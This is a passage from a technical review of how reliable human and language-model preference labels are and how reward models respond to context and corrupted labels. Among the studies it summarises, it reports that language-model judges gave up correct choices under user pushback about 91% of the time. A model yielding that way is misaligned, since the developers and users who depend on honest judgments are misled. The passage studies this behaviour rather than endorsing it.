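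Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%. For 39 of the 50 people, all four swaps went unreported. Wu also checked which response each justification described:

| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the displayed response was not the one chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Matched the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the rejected response on display | 42 | 21.0% |
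| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One pair of responses explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that described the connection with the planet Venus, then saw the other, which called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised the second response for its "specific and accurate information" and cited its claim about the object's brightness. Reasons that people sincerely give for a choice they did not make are called confabulations.

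Language models sorted the justifications into these categories. A manual check and a second round of review by models followed. The second round changed 13 classifications, so the boundary between the categories is less certain than the number of reported swaps.

Some participants may also have noticed a swap without saying so. Wu cites another choice-blindness experiment, in which pupil measurements suggest that some people who seemed to miss a swap had detected it. In Wu's own study, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine people described it afterwards although they had not reported any swap. A paid worker might assume that the website had made a mistake and carry on without reporting it.

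Wu argues that the distinction makes no practical difference, because a participant who notices the swap but doesn't object gives the developer the same corrupted label. But in ordinary annotation, nobody switches the response after the choice, and even in this experiment, participants made their choices before the swap. The 91% therefore doesn't measure the error rate of preference labels or how many people would choose differently if asked again. Wu lists a test of repeated choices as future work.

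The result is better evidence about memory and explanation than about preference. Participants read two unfamiliar texts, often on subjects they had no reason to care about, then had to recognise one without seeing the other. Someone could prefer the clearer response every time and still forget which sentences it contained. Among justifications that clearly matched one of the responses, from participants who had not reported a swap, 62% matched the original choice, which suggests that many people retained some of their reasons. In the other 38%, people defended a response they had rejected seconds or minutes earlier, so a written rationale is not reliable evidence of why someone gave a label.

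Choice blindness can still be relevant to the stability of preferences if a false belief about an earlier choice changes later choices. Wu cites experiments in which swapped choices affected people's later preferences for faces and their voting intentions. Repeating the chatbot comparisons after a swap would show whether swaps also affect later preferences there.

### The same trick on language-model judges

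Developers often use language models in place of human annotators, so Wu ran a related test on fifteen models that eight companies released in 2024 or 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. The experimenter then replied as if the model had chosen the other response and asked what made that response stronger.

Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. This test was easier than the one for people because the conversation still contained both responses and the model's original reasoning. When Wu had the models give their initial choice as a letter without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly every false attribution, presumably from the responses themselves.

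Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, the experimenter correctly stated which response the model had chosen, said the other was much better, and asked the model to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. (Wu excluded two models because a coding error had mixed the two conditions.) So a model can abandon its choice even when it has an accurate record of that choice. The human participants faced no such pressure, so we can't use the experiment to compare how stable people's and models' judgments are.

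### Asking again three days later

Showing the same person the same pair twice directly tests whether their preference is stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. In the main study, people compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, only one of which used personal information about them. They could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

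When the ten participants judged pairs of responses again, they preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs on which they had originally called one response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) for those on which they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the weaker preferences too inconsistent and used only the stronger ones to test their models. But the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance with so few judgments, and the judgments aren't independent because they come from only ten people.

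The Bradley-Terry model assumes that choices are noisy, so a repeat rate of 68% does not imply that about a third of the preferences were not real. Leaving ties aside, someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time on each occasion will pick the same response twice 68% of the time. The result therefore fits a stable score gap of about 1.4 with ordinary noise. It fits equally well if people judge consistently within each session but want something different three days later, perhaps because they no longer need the answer to their query. Several repeats in each session would help to separate these explanations, since noise would also appear within a session.

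Averages over many people can be much more stable than individual answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly divided its human judgments into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The reliability between the halves was 0.975 when the ads carried a label and 0.966 when they did not. But both halves came from people using the same interface, so a bias that the interface produced in everyone would appear in both and would not lower the reliability.

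### What nobody has tested on preference labels

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a third response changes annotators' choice between two others. A simple experiment would have one group compare responses A and B, and another choose from A, B and a worse version of A. If a larger share of the second group chose A, the attraction effect would carry over to text. Tests on AI models can't replace this experiment, and their results conflict. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* reports an attraction effect when GPT models chose between job candidates, though not for every job and decoy. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that sorts text into categories. Adding a category similar to a wrong answer took probability away from that answer, as the bus example would predict.

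No one seems to have deliberately tired a random half of a group of preference annotators and compared their labels with the rest, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strained annotators remains untested. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. This looks like fatigue, but the trend was clear for only two of the three annotators, and no rested group labelled the same texts for comparison.

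Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game exhausted participants, which would explain why the training did not carry over. These participants reported more trouble focusing than those who had learned the simpler rule. Because the two groups had learned different rules, the experiment can't isolate the effect of fatigue.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked where annotators direct their attention by blurring the text of 1,000 preference items, so that 300 participants had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Participants reread something in 54% of trials, most often the response they went on to choose. They disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses, so they could easily miss mistakes there. Longer reading times were associated with lower agreement between annotators,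 perhaps because people spend longer on pairs that are hard to judge.

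## Patterns in existing preference datasets

Experiments on preference annotators are rare, but companies and researchers have published millions of labels that people gave under ordinary conditions. If stable scores explained these labels, log-odds would sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, apart from sampling error, and a person who rated the same response twice would usually give it a similar rating. Both predictions fail to some extent, though a few published figures overstate the size of the failures.

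### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The platform gives each model a single Bradley-Terry score. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing tested whether such scores can fit the votes. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons between 64 models, dropped the ties (31%), and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest group of models connected by these pairs had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

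The best-fitting scores reproduce most of the variation in log-odds between pairs. The remainder, the cyclic part, made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes. It can be present even when the majority preferences don't form a cycle.

Sampling error alone would produce some cyclic part, because 100 votes give only a rough estimate of a pair's log-odds. Xing estimated how much with a parametric bootstrap, generating artificial votes as if the best-fitting scores were exactly right, with as many votes for each pair as in the real data. Across 2,000 artificial datasets, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% and rarely reached the observed 4.2% (p = 0.008).

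The misfit is very small. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the scores with a model that gives every pair its own probability produced a statistic of 70.6, whereas sampling error alone would give about 43. Spread over 15,001 votes, the excess is about 0.0013 bits per vote, roughly the loss from predicting an even split when the true split is 52 to 48. If ties count as half a win for each model, the evidence for misfit weakens to p = 0.06. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), which analyses elections, joke ratings and a fighting game, notes that large misfits are rare in pairwise contests.

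Xing suggests that limited attention could be the cause. The cyclic share was highest for coding prompts, at 8.1% compared with an expected 4.5%, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.088). The share for mathematics prompts was no higher than expected.

Pooling could produce the same pattern even if every voter followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose that on coding prompts model A is 2 points better than B and C, which are equally good. On writing prompts, A and B are equally good and C is 2 points worse. If half the votes come from each kind of prompt, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. Scores that matched the first two figures would predict only 83% for the third.

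Arena's voters seem to want different things. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings for different languages to a newer release of about 89,000 comparisons between 52 models. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, so chance may have strongly affected individual placings. But the scores were much more spread out within language groups than within random groups.

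Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel against an opposing vote on the same pair of models (their abstract says nearly two-thirds). This is weaker evidence of conflicting tastes than it sounds, because the same share would cancel if all voters agreed that one model was slightly better and each chose it 64% of the time. The release doesn't identify voters, so nobody can check whether opposing votes come from people with different tastes or from noisy judgments by people with the same taste.

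The platform also chooses which models to compare, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that Bradley-Terry scoring assumes an unbiased sample of comparisons. The platform's own paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), calculates uncertainty with a method that remains valid when the Bradley-Terry assumptions fail.

### Votes between closely related models

In a much larger test, on 1.8 million Arena votes, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*) found that the scores fail predictably for closely related models. They classified pairs of models by how closely they were related before looking at any votes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, but their results against other models implied 60.3%.

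| Relation between the two models | Log-odds relative to the Bradley-Terry prediction | Same, in a smaller 2025 release |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 times | 1.24 times |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 times | 1.15 times |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 times | 1.17 times |
| Unrelated (the reference) | 1 | 1 |

One explanation is that near-copies share most of their quirks, so a voter's opinion of those quirks cancels out and the vote depends on the few differences. If a voter's errors about two responses have correlation ρ, the noise in the comparison is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A multiplier of 1.37 would require a ρ of about 0.47, assuming that errors about unrelated models are independent.

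Bakshi and colleagues argue that limited attention predicts the opposite, because similar responses should be harder to tell apart. This is a fair objection to one version of the idea, but Xing's model allows attention to take any value. A difference may also be easier to spot when two responses have the same layout, and similarity in wording did predict decisive votes better than similarity in meaning.

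Pooling is hard to rule out as an explanation here too. Giving each model a separate score for each of 20 prompt topics did not remove the effect, but topics are broad, and the data cannot separate similarity between responses from differences between voters. A test by Bakshi and colleagues, with language models as judges, suggests that pooling can matter a lot. The judges chose among three responses, where the third was either a near-copy of the first or unrelated to it. Compared with the unrelated response, the near-copy raised the second response's log-odds against the first by 0.10 when prompts were pooled, as the bus example would predict, but by only 0.03 within prompts, which could be chance.

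Correcting for relationships between models barely changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. No model moves by more than 8 points, on a scale where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. The error matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one.

Similarity between responses could also matter for reward models, since two responses sampled from the same language model are near-copies. In a dataset of human judgments on summaries, comparisons between two outputs of the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as the scores predicted, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

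### Removing inconsistent annotators

Arena's votes are anonymous, so they can't show whether individuals contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets that do identify annotators. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello".

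The 20% can't be read as an error rate for repeated judgments, because the prompts or responses differed in more than half of the 136 pairs, and some of the differences in ratings may have been deserved. Only 44 pairs had the same prompt, response and model, and the paper doesn't report how many identical items people rated consistently. PRISM's participants also saw up to four responses at once. A plain greeting might get a high rating beside a broken response and a low one beside a warmer greeting, which would be a menu effect and not a lack of preferences. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, but this figure seems to come from a pool of about 44,000 pairs.

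In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs to be the same request in different words. Within these pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters in general may have disagreed about one pair. The two prompts in that pair asked for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and they received average ratings of 80 and 65.

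For their main analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings.

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most people's average ratios were below 1. People with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than people with above-median ratios.

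The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes them as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators. Removing one of two equal halves would shift the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The abstract also says that filtering reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed results, which simulate panels of five annotators, 17 of the 150 labels (11%) change when only the more consistent half is used, and 11 change when only the less consistent half is used. The 18.6% seems to combine these two counts. Some labels would probably also change with a random half of the annotators, especially as the dataset deliberately contains many borderline prompts, but the analysis doesn't include that comparison.

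A larger problem is that the ratio compares ratings of *different* prompts. Here are two imaginary raters who give every prompt either 90 or 10 and would give the same ratings if asked again:

| | Strict rater | Permissive rater |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all prompts rated 90 | 50% | 20% |
| Ratings of five prompts on one theme | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90, 90, 10, 10, 10 |
| Variance within the theme | 0 | 1,920 |
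| Average variance of five random prompts | About 1,610 | About 1,030 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0 | About 1.9 |

The filter would remove the permissive rater for objecting only to the worst requests on the theme. This could help explain why people with high ratios gave lower harm ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a permissive bias in unstable judgments.

Some evidence suggests that differences between these raters are real. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 100 of a person's ratings and asked it to predict the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones, though personal traits explained only about 2% of the variance. Some of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, and Li and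 colleagues did not test permissive raters separately. Still, the results suggest that a filter based on the inconsistency ratio could remove people with stable, unusual views. Having people rate the same prompts again would show how many such people it removes.

### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) studies disagreement between annotators in two datasets, MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). It counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every preference was slight or a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverge in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, or a little above 30% across both datasets.

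That much disagreement does not rule out a single score with ordinary noise. If four annotators each independently picked the better response 80% of the time, they would fail to agree on 59% of pairs. The case for systematic causes depends more on what the responses were like. Three of the researchers labelled 50 diverging pairs from each dataset with possible causes, often more than one per pair:

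| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The causes they propose are plausible, and several are forms of hidden context. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Which is better depends on what the user wanted. But the researchers looked for causes only in pairs that people disagreed about. Differences in length may be just as common among pairs that everyone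 agreed on, in which case length would explain little of the disagreement.

A known cause of disagreement does not always indicate a difference in values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes disagreement that comes from the text, from the task and from the annotator, and notes that these sources can interact. An annotator may prefer a longer answer because they enjoy detail, because the instructions made thoroughness sound important, or because they missed an error near the end.

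### One pattern, several mechanisms

The Arena votes are strong evidence that one stable score per model does not fit them exactly. They provide less evidence about scores for individual responses, because when a prompt has only two responses, some score gap between them always fits the votes.

A developer cannot infer the cause of a misfit from win rates alone, even when the misfit is clear. The win rates of 69%, 69% and 88% in the coding and writing example came from pooling two kinds of prompt. A single kind of prompt would produce the same rates if the value gaps were 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6 and voters found A and C easier to compare, giving that pair an attention multiplier of 1.25 instead of 1. The developer would need separate scores for coding and writing only in the first case, and could distinguish the two cases by recording the type of each prompt.

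## Tests of trained reward models: sensitivity to context and to unstable labels

Recording what a user wants is useful only if the reward model's scores depend on that information. The scores should also stay much the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the wording of the request. Researchers have tested trained reward models for both properties, and have trained others on deliberately mixed or corrupted labels.

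Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the first problem in two. A prompt only partly conveys what its writer intends, so a reward model can misjudge how likely each context is, or misjudge the responses given the context. For two responses, let p(z) be the true probability of context z and Δ(z) the true value gap in that context, and let p̂(z) and Δ̂(z) be the model's estimates. The error in the average gap is then at most

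Σ p(z) · |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first sum is the error in judging responses and the second is the error in inferring the context. The total error is Σ p(z)Δ(z) − Σ p̂(z)Δ̂(z), and adding and subtracting Σ p(z)Δ̂(z) splits it into these two sums.

In the earlier mole example, the gardening answer's advantage is 2 points for the 60% of users with a lawn mole and −4 for the rest, or −0.4 on average. If a model puts the share of lawn moles at 70% and the gaps at 2.5 and −3, its average is 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.85, which is wrong by 1.25. The first sum in the bound is 0.7 and the second is 0.55, which also add up to 1.25. The bound equals the error here because every mistake favours the gardening answer. Mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel, making the error smaller than the bound.

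The bound applies to models whose overall score is an average of their scores in each context. Standard training on pooled labels produces a Borda ranking instead, so the bound mainly supports building reward models in two steps.

### When the context reverses the preference

To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 paired examples. Both examples in a pair have the same prompt and responses, but their contexts call for opposite choices. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response emphasises nutrition and history, and the other economics. The context is either a one-sentence criterion or a scenario, such as a nutrition class or a business competition. A model that ignores the context can get only about half the answers right.

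| Model | No context | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13 billion parameters | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral RM after training on similar pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

These reward models use context to choose between two reasonable responses, but they do much worse when the context conflicts with general quality. Pitis and colleagues told the models, in an instruction added to real Chatbot Arena prompts, that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction should have disagreed with most of the original voters. UltraRM still agreed with them 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. The retrained Mistral model's agreement fell further, from 77.2%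 to 51.8%.

Context also helped less with ordinary preference data. When GPT-4 inferred a context for each Arena comparison from the prompt and responses, the retrained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 was also shown which response the voter had chosen, but a context written with that information can reveal the choice the model is supposed to predict.

A single description of a user can help a reward model predict that user's choices across many prompts. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses for each. The retrained model matched 52.8% of these choices without a profile, 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32 earlier choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real people's preferences may be harder to infer, since their choices don't follow a written profile.

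Reward models still make many errors on more recent benchmarks. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected 1,097 tasks, each with four responses in different styles. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that made it the best of the four. For the task of defining armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs. When models had to pick the right response out of all four, the best score was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

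*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences that the prompt leaves out, whereas in *RMGAP* the prompt contains the information needed to choose. It starts from 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that the asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the points and another that avoided them. The most accurate reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the one that covered the points 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic.

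In the main test the models received only the question and nothing about the person, so this figure does not measure personalisation. Any accuracy above 50% has to come from qualities that people in general like. Ma and colleagues also attribute it to overlap between personal and general preferences, and their human raters found the intended responses somewhat more helpful (about 4.9 out of 5, against 4.3 to 4.6).

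Adding the person's past questions to the input made the reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. In terms of the two-part bound, these reward models could use a stated context but were poor at inferring it from past questions.

### How much of a score comes from the prompt

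A reward model might also score responses largely without regard to the prompt. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using reward models for mathematics, which learn from whether solutions are correct and not from human preferences. In one experiment, a small reward model scored 16 solutions to each problem, and the researchers selected the one with the highest score. The selected solutions were correct 66.5% of the time on average across four benchmarks, and 66.1% of the time when the researchers deleted the question from the model's input. Without any selection, the figure was 64.4%.

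A written solution usually repeats enough of the problem for a reader to infer the question, so deleting the question may have removed little information. Pairing a solution with the wrong question, or changing the numbers in the question, changed the scores more than deleting the question did. The reward model was therefore sensitive to mismatches between question and solution, even though it hardly needed the question to rank solutions.

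Reward models for general use depend much more on the prompt. *Poolwise* took responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses, and scored each one after its own prompt and after four others chosen at random. Across five public reward models, responses scored highest after their own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The wrong prompts lowered scores by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Even prompts on a related task lowered them by 1.1 to 2.6.

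Preference labels do not determine these differences, because each difference includes the gap between two prompt constants. The networks must have learned to penalise irrelevant answers by generalising from comparisons within prompts. This is reassuring, although an answer to a completely different question is easy to recognise as irrelevant.

### Changes that should not matter

Rewording a prompt has a small effect on scores. In *Poolwise*, a language model wrote three paraphrases of each prompt, and the differences between them accounted for only 1% to 5% of the total variance in scores. This percentage doesn't measure how often the ranking of responses changed. A new wording might raise every response's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged, or it might slightly change the gap between two responses with close scores and reverse their order.

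Zhou and Li measure rankings directly. A reward model passes their consistency test on a task if it ranks the four responses in the same order under three wordings of the prompt. They found that reward models with a numerical output tended to combine accuracy with consistency better than language models that generate a judgment. The test is strict, since a single swap between two nearly equal responses counts as a failure. However, a model that ignored the prompt completely would always pass, so consistency is informative only alongside accuracy.

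Technical details can matter more than wording. Most reward models compute the score from the last token they process, usually a special marker that ends the text. When *Poolwise* left this marker out, the penalty for a random wrong prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of five models. Omitting the marker doesn't change the quality of the response, so developers risk misleading scores if they run a reward model with software that differs even slightly from what its makers used.

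The source of a response can also affect its score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) examined responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked text from the language model they were built on, or from closely related models, slightly higher than other reward models did. The training data may partly explain this, because reward models trained on one developer's preference data also favoured that developer's language model.

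### Training on two objectives at once

Other experiments change the labels instead of the inputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the Anthropic dataset, whose annotators judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, so pooling the labels makes the objective a hidden context. They trained one reward model on each half of the data and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. They counted how often each model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak above a safe one.

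| Training labels and type of reward model | Harmful response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, normal distribution of scores | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, judged by a low percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, distribution over fixed score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
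| Same, judged by a low percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last four rows are for distributional reward models, which give each response a range of scores. In the simpler version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted probability that response a beats response b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Responses that annotators with different objectives judge very differently should get a large σ.

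When Siththaranjan and colleagues compared responses by average score, the distributional models did worse than the standard one. The improvement came from comparing responses by their first percentile instead, which for a normal distribution is about μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a harmful but useful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its first percentile is about −6, compared with −0.7 for the refusal.

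The distributions can also indicate how much hidden context a dataset contains. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the total variance in scores that came from differences between the responses' mean scores. With the normal version, the share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. But ordinary mistakes also widen the distributions, so a low share doesn't show that annotators had different objectives. In this case, the researchers already knew that the objectives differed. They tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a chatbot on them, so a finished chatbot may give harmful answers more or less often than the jailbreak figures suggest.

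One can instead tell the reward model each annotator's objective, but, as we have seen, this fails when each objective appears with only one kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried to fix this by adding synthetic labels for the missing combinations of objective and prompt type. The more of these combinations they included in training, the better the models predicted them. Giving each objective its own output layer, on top of a shared representation of the text, also helped.

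Adding a second network that learned to guess the objective from the shared representation improved results further. Training penalised the representation for making this guess easy, which discouraged the reward model from treating the type of prompt as the objective. This penalty helped most when prompts and objectives were strongly linked, but none of the designs worked when the link was perfect, because changing the architecture can't supply the missing judgments.

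### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu, who also ran the choice-blindness experiment, measured how much damage wrong labels do. Wu trained reward models on the same Anthropic dataset after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of the 160,800 training pairs, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. The average margin, meaning the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, fell to half its original size at 16.3% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and at 32.6% for one with 2 billion. The smaller model's accuracy fell much more slowly:

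| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Wu presents this as a troubling insensitivity, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts most of it. Suppose 73% of labels favour response A, and a random 30% of all labels are then swapped. A's share becomes

0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.592,

so A still leads, but the score gap falls from 1 to 0.37. As long as fewer than half the labels are swapped, random swaps shrink every gap and reverse none. With unlimited data, accuracy wouldn't fall at all until the rate reached 50%, when the labels would contain no information. The small losses at lower rates come from having to learn a weaker signal from a limited number of labels.

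On any one pair, random swaps therefore act like a smaller prompt scale. The developer can't distinguish random swaps from less reliable judges. A gap of 0.37 instead of 1 makes the penalty for moving away from the reference model effectively 2.7 times as strong.

Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores rose with the number of candidates even at 50%, but random scores would too, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of four.

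At a 10% swap rate, 11% of test pairs changed order relative to the model trained on the original labels, and at a 30% swap rate, 20% did. Some of these changes may have little to do with the swaps. In *Poolwise*, which used different models and data, retraining a reward model with the same settings changed the order of 15% to 19% of pairs.

Systematic label errors can do more harm than random ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, 40% of test pairs changed order, almost as many as after swapping half of all labels at random (44%). Swapping the 30% with the largest margins changed the order of only 23%. In both conditions, every label in the selected group was wrong, so training pushed the model toward the opposite preference on those pairs instead of a weaker one. Unstable judgments on close pairs would probably do less harm, since someone who can't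 decide is more likely to choose at random than to pick the worse response every time.

Wu also reports that scores follow response length more closely as more labels are swapped, with a correlation that rises from 0.16 to 0.39 at 50% swapped. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a Pearson correlation, which uses the size of scores, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 at 30% swapped but was back at 0.15 at 50%. Longer responses did rank higher at 50%, where the labels were pure noise.

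### What held-out accuracy cannot detect

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which they set aside before training. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher. Take a pair on which 73 of 100 held-out labels favour A, and four reward models that all score A higher:

| Scores of A and B | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0 | 73% | 0.67 |
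| 1 and 0 | 73% | 0.58 |
| 5 and 0 | 73% | 1.36 |
| 11 and 10 | 73% | 0.58 |

The average loss does depend on the size of the gap, so tracking it would reveal some errors that accuracy misses. But both measures are the same for the second and fourth models, which differ only in the prompt constant.

If two explanations of the labels give every training comparison the same probabilities, they also do so for held-out comparisons, because those come from the same people under the same conditions. Held-out comparisons therefore can't resolve anything that the training comparisons leave unidentified. For example, they can't distinguish confident labelers who fear errors from unsure ones who don't, or a large value gap that labelers judge carelessly from a small one that they judge carefully.

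*Poolwise* shows how this can make a reward model worse at selecting responses across prompts. It compares a version trained only on the differences between people's ratings of responses to the same prompt with a version trained on both those differences and each prompt's average rating. Each version then selected the 30% of responses it scored highest from a pool covering 1,123 new prompts. The version trained only on differences had the higher accuracy within prompts, 76.1% against 75.3%, but people had rated the responses it selected 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. A smaller model gave a similar result.

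Prompt constants are meaningful even in models trained only on comparisons. For six public reward models, *Poolwise* subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left accuracy unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three trained only on pairwise comparisons, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points.

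The comparisons had not fixed these models' constants, but generalisation had apparently given the constants some relation to quality. More comparisons could not have shown a developer this relation, and *Poolwise* could find it only with ratings on a common scale. Developers also cannot rely on it everywhere. On HelpSteer2, between 34% and 64% of the variance in the six models' scores was between prompts, while human ratings hardly varied between prompts. It is also unclear how much a finished language model benefits from better selection. The researchers found no detectable difference between models trained on data selected with and without the subtraction.

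Low accuracy can be as hard to interpret as high accuracy. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on Anthropic's dataset, and none reached 0.74 on a standard measure of how well scores separate chosen from rejected responses. The best result rose to 0.84 when they supplied each response's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. All four can be calculated from the text, so the original models had failed to use information already in their input, and hidden context or careless annotators cannot be the whole explanation for the low scores.

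Held-out accuracy can also miss problems that more data *would* solve. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built a reward that was one-quarter truthfulness and three-quarters instruction-following, using scores from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on held-out examples similar to the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the correlation was negative, so that the more truthful response often followed instructions less well, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

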